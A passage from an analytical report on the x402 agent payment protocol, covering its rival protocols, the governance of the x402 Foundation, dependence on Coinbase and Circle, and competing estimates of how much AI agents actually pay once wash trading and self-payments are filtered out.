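Visa argues for using cards when an agent shops for a person, such as by booking a flight. The merchant already accepts cards, and the card networks have decades of experience with fraud. The issuer knows who the customer is, can lend them the money and can reverse a charge. An ordinary x402 payment has no issuer to do any of this.

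Agents also weaken the case for cards. Visa acknowledges that dispute rules assume a human buyer and one clear order. These rules work poorly when an agent makes thousands of purchases an hour, or pays another agent that pays a third.

Visa concludes that cards suit consumer-sized purchases and stablecoins suit small payments between programs. Visa funded the research and offers both card and stablecoin products, so this conclusion serves its interests, but a calculation of the fees also supports it.

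### Which protocol does what

Several of x402's supposed rivals do a different job. The table sorts the main ones by the part of a purchase they handle.

| Protocol | Developed by | Main job | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Coinbase, later with Cloudflare and others | Moving money | A web server asks for payment, and the buyer's software sends a signed one |
| Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Stripe and Tempo, with contributions from Visa | Moving money | A program pays a server in stablecoins or ordinary currency |
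| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | Proving permission | Signed records show what the user wanted and approved |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Proving permission | An agent signs its requests so that a shop can recognize it |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI and Stripe | Running a checkout | The agent and shop exchange the cart, delivery options, total and payment details |

MPP, the closest competitor to x402, launched in mid-March 2026. Tempo is a payments blockchain that Stripe helped create. Visa describes MPP as a two-party design, whereas x402 sellers usually rely on a third party called a facilitator. MPP also supports payments in ordinary currency through tokens that stand in for the customer's payment details. This could suit a merchant that already uses Stripe and doesn't want to hold USDC. A seller can accept both protocols, but its server and the buyer's software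 must both support the one used for a given sale.

When Google released AP2 in September 2025, it also published an extension, developed with Coinbase and others, for paying through x402. Using the two together could help tie an exact payment to a product, because an AP2 record can describe the cart the user approved. The seller's software would still have to check that the record and the payment belong to the same purchase.

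ACP is for shopping. To buy the rain gauge, the insurance analyst's agent has to choose a model, give an address and pick a delivery option before the shop can calculate the total. x402 has no standard steps for this.

In principle, one purchase could use several of these protocols. The shop could recognize the agent through Visa's protocol, agree on the order through ACP, check the analyst's approval through AP2 and charge a card. A merchant is unlikely to need every protocol, though, because their functions partly overlap. ACP, for example, can also pass limited payment details to the shop. For a 50-cent rainfall file, x402 alone may be enough.

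The companies behind these protocols are backing more than one. Stripe helped develop MPP and ACP but also supports x402. Visa has its own protocol, contributed to MPP and joined the x402 Foundation. Their support is weak evidence that x402 will win, because a large payment company risks much less by joining than by being left out.

### Who governs x402

Coinbase and Cloudflare announced plans for an x402 foundation in 2025. On April 2, 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects, said it would run the new body and take over the protocol from Coinbase. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) named Stripe as the third founder and reported 20 other members, including Microsoft, Google and American Express.

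The foundation began operating on July 14 with 40 members, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Seventeen are Premier Members:

- **Payments and commerce:** Adyen, American Express, Fiserv, Mastercard, Shopify, Stripe and Visa
- **Cloud and internet services:** Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Google
- **Crypto:** Circle, Coinbase, Monad Foundation, MoonPay, Ripple, Solana Foundation and Stellar Development Foundation

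Microsoft was not on the July list.

The Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, as amended on May 14, sets the membership rules. A Premier Member pays $200,000 a year and appoints one person to the governing board. Premier membership is limited to 20 unless the board votes to allow more. Each Premier Member must show a substantial investment in x402, for example by assigning two full-time engineers or adding x402 to its products. General Members pay $25,000 to $75,000, depending on their number of employees, and share one seat. Nonprofits and government bodies can join for free as Associate Members but get no seat.

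With the July membership, Coinbase would have one of 18 votes on a full board. A company and its subsidiaries can hold at most one seat, so Coinbase can't control the board through its own votes. The Linux Foundation or its affiliate must own the trademarks, so Coinbase can't prevent others from using the name through trademark ownership.

The board approves the budget, handles publicity and can set up tests that software must pass to count as compatible. The charter explicitly gives it no power over technical decisions, which come under a separate technical charter. One vote in 18 is therefore a poor measure of Coinbase's influence over the code. That influence also depends on how many engineers Coinbase assigns and whether other members' engineers review and change what Coinbase's engineers write.

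Payment companies, cloud providers and blockchain groups hold most of the membership seats, and consumers have none of their own. A proposal to let buyers recover money from dishonest sellers would need support from companies that might have to pay for it.

### What remains dependent on Coinbase and Circle

Coinbase's *x402 Foundation* describes the protocol as free of lock-in to any one provider. The foundation itself likewise promises that x402 will never force anyone to rely on a single party. This is a fair description of the code, since anyone can run a facilitator and x402 works with other tokens and blockchains.

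Armstrong said in May that more than 90% of agents' stablecoin payments on blockchains, by volume, happened on Base, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). In July he said that most agent transactions used USDC, Base and x402. He gave no data with either statement. In the sample that You and colleagues collected on Base, Coinbase's facilitator handled the great majority of x402 payments.

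The facilitator is easier to replace than Base or USDC. A seller using the "exact" scheme can switch facilitators without its buyers having to do anything, though it may lose its place in the Bazaar.

Leaving Base is harder because the buyers have to move too. If the weather company accepts payment only on Solana, an agent with USDC on Base can't pay until someone moves its money or gives it a second wallet. Coinbase says it is working to decentralize Base, which would reduce its control over the network. A Base token is part of that work, but Haas gave no date for it in July.

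USDC is probably the hardest to replace. Armstrong argued in July that people stay with a stablecoin they know because they don't want to pay for a conversion every time they use it. Agents and sellers that already hold USDC have the same reason to stay, but holding it also exposes them to its risks. In March 2023, USDC briefly fell below 90 cents after Silicon Valley Bank, which held part of its reserves, failed. The x402 Foundation has no say over how Circle manages those reserves.

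Coinbase has a financial reason to keep USDC in first place. Coinbase (2026) said in its third-quarter results that it had received about half of all income from USDC over the past year, and that its products held about 30% of the supply. Coinbase also owns shares in Circle. Haas said the contract between the two companies will renew on the same terms.

Even so, Coinbase and Circle are preparing to depend less on each other. Coinbase has joined the group behind Open USD, a planned competitor to USDC, and Armstrong says he wants deals with every major stablecoin. On September 16, Circle launched its own blockchain, Arc, which gives USDC users an alternative to Base.

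Large customers may also demand a share of the income. On the July call, Ken Worthington of JPMorgan pointed to Hyperliquid, a crypto trading platform that had used its large USDC holdings to secure most of the income from them. Haas replied that Coinbase was happy to share income to get USDC more widely used. A company running millions of agents could try the same if the agents' wallets held enough money.

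Competition of this kind could reduce Coinbase's control more than the foundation can. The foundation can keep x402 open to other tokens and networks, but it can't make Coinbase accept them from agents at Coinbase Business checkouts.

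## How much agents pay through x402

The figures Coinbase gave in July and August show little about how much agents pay. The figures of roughly 5,000 business customers and $1 billion in combined payments and trading date from the year before Coinbase opened agent payments to all those customers. Coinbase published its count of more than 100,000 payments through links, checkouts and invoices 19 days after that opening, but the count doesn't separate agents from people. The documentation traffic figure does concern agents, but it measures visits to the documentation rather than payments.

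The purchases Coelho-Prabhu listed for The Block were model credits, domain names and cloud storage, but he didn't say how many there were or what they were worth. In *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Levine adds more examples, mostly tools for programmers. Firecrawl charges a cent to collect data from the web, Browserbase rents out browser sessions, and Freepik generates images. Merit Systems sells business contact data for pennies per request to sales teams, whose agents pay automatically. Levine, who invests in crypto companies for a16z crypto, bought the data for his article through x402 for $0.47.

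The companies selling those programmers' tools also take cards. Customers might plausibly choose x402 instead because it lets them try a service once without a subscription. Researchers have to count payments on the blockchain to find out how often anyone uses it.

### What a blockchain record leaves out

An x402 payment on Base leaves a public record of the paying wallet, the receiving wallet, the sum, the time and the address that submitted it. The record doesn't include the web request that led to the payment. Suppose the weather company receives 50 cents from each of three wallets. The first payment came from an analyst who clicked a button, the second from a script that buys the same file every morning, and the third from an AI agent that decided by itself that it needed rainfall data. All three leave the same kind of record, and so would a test payment by the company's own engineer.

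A wallet's behavior over time doesn't help much in telling fake trading from genuine agent activity. Investigators of fake trading look for wallets that transact around the clock and repeat identical small sums, but *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a genuine agent does that too.

Sellers can also inflate payment counts cheaply, because the facilitator pays the gas. A seller can fund a second wallet, buy from itself a million times and get its money back. Dollar totals can be inflated the same way, since a seller that pays itself the same $5 a thousand times adds $5,000 to x402's volume and still has the $5. Sellers have a motive to do this because x402scan, a public tracking site, ranks services by completed transactions.

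Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators spent $355,583 on gas for the 136.7 million payments they studied, or about a quarter of a cent each. A second estimate, from a larger sample, was $142,996. Coinbase's facilitator fee has made it more expensive to inflate payment figures since January 2026, but a million payments in one month would still cost a seller only $999.

### Sorting 136.7 million payments

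The study covers 280 days on Base, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. All four of its researchers also worked on *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, the security study described earlier.

Nothing on the blockchain labels a payment as x402, so the paper counts only payments that meet two conditions: the USDC contract recorded the use of a signed authorization, and one of 30 known facilitators submitted it. This gives 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. Broader definitions give much larger totals. Signed authorizations of every kind came to $772 million, because other services use them too. All USDC transfers sent by any address that had ever submitted such an authorization came to $42.3 billion.

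Next, they linked wallets that got their first money from the same source, or whose addresses shared an ending too unusual to be chance. They didn't count exchanges as a shared source, since that would have linked thousands of strangers who had bought USDC on the same exchange. Then they sorted every payment by what they could prove from its record.

| Category | What the record shows | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
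|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money stayed inside a completely closed group | 21.20% | $23.86 million | 54.08% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.42 million | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The researchers found no link between payer and recipient | 15.02% | $12.84 million | 29.09% |

Three wallets account for almost all the payments in the first category. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

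The internal category is harder to interpret. Its largest group belongs to lnpay, which advertises a payment gateway. One funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's own wallet. That wallet received $415,765, and 98.34% of it went back to the funder.

That looks like someone moving the same money in circles, and it may be, but a company with real customers could produce much the same pattern on the blockchain. For example, a company might hold money for 300 customers, give each customer's agent a wallet and also sell the data those agents buy. It would fund every wallet from one account and return the revenue to that account. Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent. They compare such payments to a payment processor's own bookkeeping, which wouldn't count as sales to independent customers.

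The first two categories make up 84.98% of payments, but this share depends partly on how much evidence it takes to link a group. The share falls to 72.38% if only groups with at least two independent signs of a link count as internal.

The researchers also trained a model on people's judgments of 438 wallets and applied it to the 457,400 payers in the unattributed category. It classified 87.82% of these wallets as behaving like manufactured traffic, though their share of the money paid may differ. The researchers are right to treat this result cautiously, because the people who labelled the wallets may have mistaken ordinary automation for fake traffic.

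### From $187,861 to $20.26 million

Ling and colleagues estimate that between $187,861 and $20,258,746 of the $44.1 million came from buyers independent of the seller, or about $670 to $72,000 per day. The lower figure is the part of the unattributed money that went to a service listed in the Bazaar. The upper figure is everything they couldn't show to be fictitious, so it includes the whole internal category.

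The top figure is a high estimate. Without the internal payments, it falls to $12.84 million, which still counts all of the $12.6 million sent to recipients outside the Bazaar as payment for something. Some of those recipients may be private services, but others may be wallets receiving ordinary transfers.

Even the bottom figure could be too high, because a seller in the Bazaar could have bought from itself with a wallet that the researchers failed to link to it. But the figure also leaves out every real seller outside the directory, which probably matters more, since a company with regular customers has little need to be listed.

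Independent buyers aren't necessarily agents, either. Wallets that paid listed services were much more active at some hours of the day than at others. On the researchers' scale, where 0 means equally active at all hours, the typical wallet scored 0.79, compared with 0.12 for the linked groups and 0.08 for the fictitious payers. The customers of real services seem to buy mostly while somebody is at work. That would fit a programmer using an agent or one running a script.

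### 25,163 listings and 249 earners

The supply of services looks much larger than it is. In June 2026 the Bazaar had 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Listings that accept payment on Base | 25,163 |
| Different wallets that those listings pay | 811 |
| Wallets that had ever received a payment | 624 |
| Wallets that had received at least $10 in total | 249 |

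Most of the drop occurs because two wallets accounted for 77% of the listings. Together they had earned about $2,234. It is fairer to count sellers than listings, and 249 of the 811 sellers, or about 31%, had met the $10 threshold. That is still a poor result for such a low threshold. Among the 624 wallets that had received anything, the median total was $3.96.

Ling and colleagues also sent one unpaid request to each of the 910 websites behind the listings. Only 474 replied with a request for payment. Some of the others may have been working but required a different kind of request, so the test probably undercounts live services.

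### The surge of late 2025

A few weeks account for much of x402's payment history. In October 2025, a meme coin (a token people buy mainly as a joke or a bet) called PING went on sale, and buyers could get it only by making small USDC payments through x402. Around October 25, the number of payments on Base jumped by almost 1.5 million a day. Dune, a blockchain data company, put that month's x402 volume at $3.9 million on Base and similar blockchains, with a peak of more than $800,000 in a day. The buyers wanted the token, but they were speculating, and no agent needed it for its work.

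The count kept rising in November, although the number of people or programs paying did not.

| Month | Wallets that paid | Payments per wallet |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 175,234 | 23 |
| November 2025 | 118,764 | 541 |
| December 2025 | 46,791 | 920 |
| January 2026 | 14,581 | 832 |

The three self-paying wallets started on November 13 and stopped on November 28. In December, lnpay and another large operator, t54, took over. November and December together had 107.3 million payments, 78% of the total for the 280 days. Any running total that includes those two months will look impressive for years, regardless of how many payments follow.

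On January 1, 2026, the day Coinbase began charging for its facilitator, the daily count fell by about 684,000 payments. Ling and colleagues can't fully separate the effect of the fee from that of the operators' own shutdowns in the same weeks. Still, a fee of a tenth of a cent shouldn't deter many buyers of a one-cent product, but it would matter a lot to someone making millions of payments only because they were free.

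### How much of it looks like agents

In his September 2026 analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge tried to estimate the agents' share directly. He started with $52.7 million in 198.9 million transactions on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million, which he considers likely commerce.

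He then applied two tests for agents. The looser one counts a wallet if a facilitator submitted its payments, they averaged less than a dollar, and the amounts varied. The stricter one also requires the wallet to have kept this up for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller. The tests put the agents' share at 7.5% and 0.6%:

$25.62 million × 0.6% ≈ $154,000

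$25.62 million × 7.5% ≈ $1.92 million

On these tests, agents spent between $154,000 and $1.9 million in about 16 months. Hodge also puts agents' spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits only the stricter test's total. The looser test's total averages about $120,000 a month.

Both tests depend on Hodge's guess that an agent will explore several services at different prices, though he acknowledges that many agents may use just one. A few hypothetical buyers show where the tests go wrong.

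| Buyer | Looser test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that buys the same one-cent web search all day | Not counted | Not counted |
| An agent that buys a $12 domain name | Not counted | Not counted |
| A script that pays three data services different small sums for months | Counted | Counted |
| A person who tries several cheap services in one afternoon | Counted | Not counted |

The first two errors look more serious to me than the last two would to a sceptic.

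Fixed prices are normal on x402, and the domain names and cloud storage that Coelho-Prabhu mentioned usually cost more than a dollar, so agents may have paid more than the $1.9 million. They may also have paid less, because scripts can pass both tests.

The earlier screens have gaps too. A ten-buyer minimum excludes a new merchant with nine real customers, but lnpay's 337 linked wallets would easily meet it.

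The stricter result of $154,000 is close to $187,861, the low end of the range from Ling and colleagues, but neither confirms the other because they cover different payments. Hodge counted payments to any recipient from wallets that behave like agents, while the $187,861 includes all payments to listed services, whether or not the payer behaved like an agent.

Hodge also reports that, after the speculation of late 2025, a single payment contract received most of the money in the first half of 2026. Spending on AI services picked up again in the middle of the year, through a router that forwards agents' payments.

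### Larger payments and returning users

Chainalysis, which analyses blockchain data for companies and governments, makes the best case that the growth is real. It published a first analysis in June 2026 and a fuller report on October 14.

In June, Chainalysis found that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value moving through x402 on Base, up from 49%, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*. The article dates the 49% to early 2025, which can't be right because Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025. Because the 95% is a share of value, a thousand one-cent purchases and one $200 purchase would produce it. It is therefore consistent with the October report, in which more than 87% of payments were under ten cents.

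The June analysis also found that wallets whose owners first sent themselves a test payment had become four times as likely to later pay someone else. Weekly retention was rising unevenly. But BTC-ECHO's *100 Millionen KI-Transaktionen* quotes Chainalysis as saying that it remained to be seen whether adoption would last.

By October the signs were stronger. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. This is probably because early users tried x402 with crypto wallets they already had, while people now create wallets to use it. The share of wallets refilled within 30 days also rose, from 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025 to 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026.

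Leftover activity from the meme coin doesn't easily explain these changes, because its buyers had no reason to keep refilling a wallet. But an operator with many wallets also funds them, starts paying within minutes and tops them up. In the study by Ling and colleagues, the fictitious payers stayed active longest. Those that lasted more than a week were active for a median of 220 days, compared with 16 days for customers of listed services.

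The refill rate also covers only wallets that paid on at least two different days, as *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, a Turkish news report, explains. Ling and colleagues found that 73% of paying wallets were active on a single day. The 89.3% therefore describes a minority of repeat payers, although the rise within that minority is still informative. Chainalysis could strengthen its case by repeating the calculation without the linked groups.

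### Why the totals differ

Visa, working with the data company Artemis, counted 109.6 million transactions and put their total value at $15.0 million. The table lists that total with the others.

| Source | Period | Blockchains | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026 | Base | Known facilitators only, then sorted by links between wallets | $44.1 million in 136.7 million payments, with $187,861 to $20.26 million possibly independent |
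| Hodge | May 2025 to about September 2026 | Base, Solana and Polygon | Self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with few buyers removed | $52.7 million before filtering, $25.62 million after |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 21, 2026 | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon | Identified wash trades and tests removed | $15.0 million in 109.6 million transactions |
| Chainalysis, in Grigera Naón | 16 months to September 2026 | Base | None reported | More than 138 million payments |

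The filters explain most of the difference between the dollar totals. Visa's total is the smallest because Visa removes suspicious payments and its data ends in April. But Visa still counts many transactions, so its filter can't be removing most of the payments Ling and colleagues call internal. Removing only the fictitious payments from their Base data would leave about 108 million transactions, close to Visa's count, although the two datasets cover different periods and blockchains.

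*Coinbase's x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gives the exact Chainalysis total for the end of September, which is only 1.8 million more than Ling and colleagues had counted by June 23. Base carried far more traffic than that over the summer, so the two counts must use different definitions of an x402 payment.

Figures from other trackers differ even more. Keyrock, a crypto trading firm, counted more than $73 million between May 2025 and April 2026, according to Coin Insider's *Crypto Rails Become AI Agents’ Payment Layer*, which is more than TRM found over a longer period. Levine compared three figures for the same 30 days: $24 million from x402's own website, about $3 million from the data company Allium, and $1.6 million from Artemis after it removed wash trades. Readers can't do much with a dollar figure for x402 unless they know what it filters out and which blockchains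 it covers.

### After the July release

Most of this evidence predates the July 23 release. Visa's data ends in April and the Base study's in June. TRM's and Chainalysis's data extends only a few weeks past the release, and neither firm reports those weeks separately.

The number of payments rose over the summer, but the average payment shrank. Cryptopolitan's *AI agents have started paying each other more often* (2026) reports 8.7 million x402 transfers in the week of August 17, the most in any week of 2026 up to then, compared with under a million a week in March.

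A small number of wallets may explain much of the rise. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found that one wallet on Base paid one recipient 13.2 million times in 52 days, at about 0.7 cents per payment. At that pace, it would have made about 7.9 million of the 9.7 million payments Bitquery counted on Base in August. On Polygon, a few hundred wallets sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen recipients.

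The $2.6 billion in the title of Bitquery's article is the value of every signed USDC authorization on five blockchains, not x402 spending. Of that money, 88% went through one contract that moves USDC between blockchains. Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, also gives an unreliable figure of $57,000 for all agent payments on Base and Polygon. For the addresses listed in the article, the one-cent payments on Polygon alone add up to that amount.

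Its data on sellers is more useful. Only 4.6% of the addresses on Base that took one to nine payments in July took any in August, compared with 91.6% of those that took 100 to 999. About 1,300 sellers took at least ten payments in July, and roughly three quarters of them were still trading a month later. Some of them may sell to people or to themselves, but that many sellers continuing to trade is better evidence of a market than any running total.

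The research firm eMarketer forecasts that AI agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales in 2026, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). That is about 27 times the total payments TRM counted on x402 since the protocol launched. Even if the forecast is far too high, agents that shop for people must mostly pay by other means.

### What agents pay Coinbase's merchants

None of the studies measures Coinbase Business checkouts separately. The closest substitute is Bitquery's count for the Commerce Payments Protocol, the escrow design that Coinbase published with Shopify. In August, one unnamed processor used the protocol on Base to collect payments at two rates.

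| Fee | Payments | Value | Merchants | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00% | 164,928 | $5,296,811 | 26 | $32 |
| 1.25% | 2,571 | $506,155 | 47 | $197 |

The processor could be Coinbase, since the two rates match FinCobra's 1% and the 1.25% in Coinbase's sample refund. But the processor handled more payments in that one month than the roughly 100,000 Coinbase Business had reported in total by August 11. If it is Coinbase, the figures probably include other Coinbase payment products.

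The average payments also look more like people shopping than software buying data for a cent, though an average can be high even when many purchases are small. Bitquery didn't separate people from agents. It takes the low number of refunds, 70 out of about 168,000 payments, as a sign that buyers were satisfied. If these are Coinbase's merchants, few refunds would be normal even if customers were unhappy, because only the merchant can start a refund.

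Batch-settlement will make counting harder, because nearly all the sales of a seller that combines them this way will seem to disappear. Trades through Coinbase for Agents don't appear in any of these counts, because they take place inside Coinbase's exchange.

Coinbase can measure agent payments much better than outside researchers can. Each checkout has separate addresses for agents and people, so it can count the two separately. Scripts can also use the agents' address, but the count would at least show how many of Coinbase's merchants have sold anything to software.
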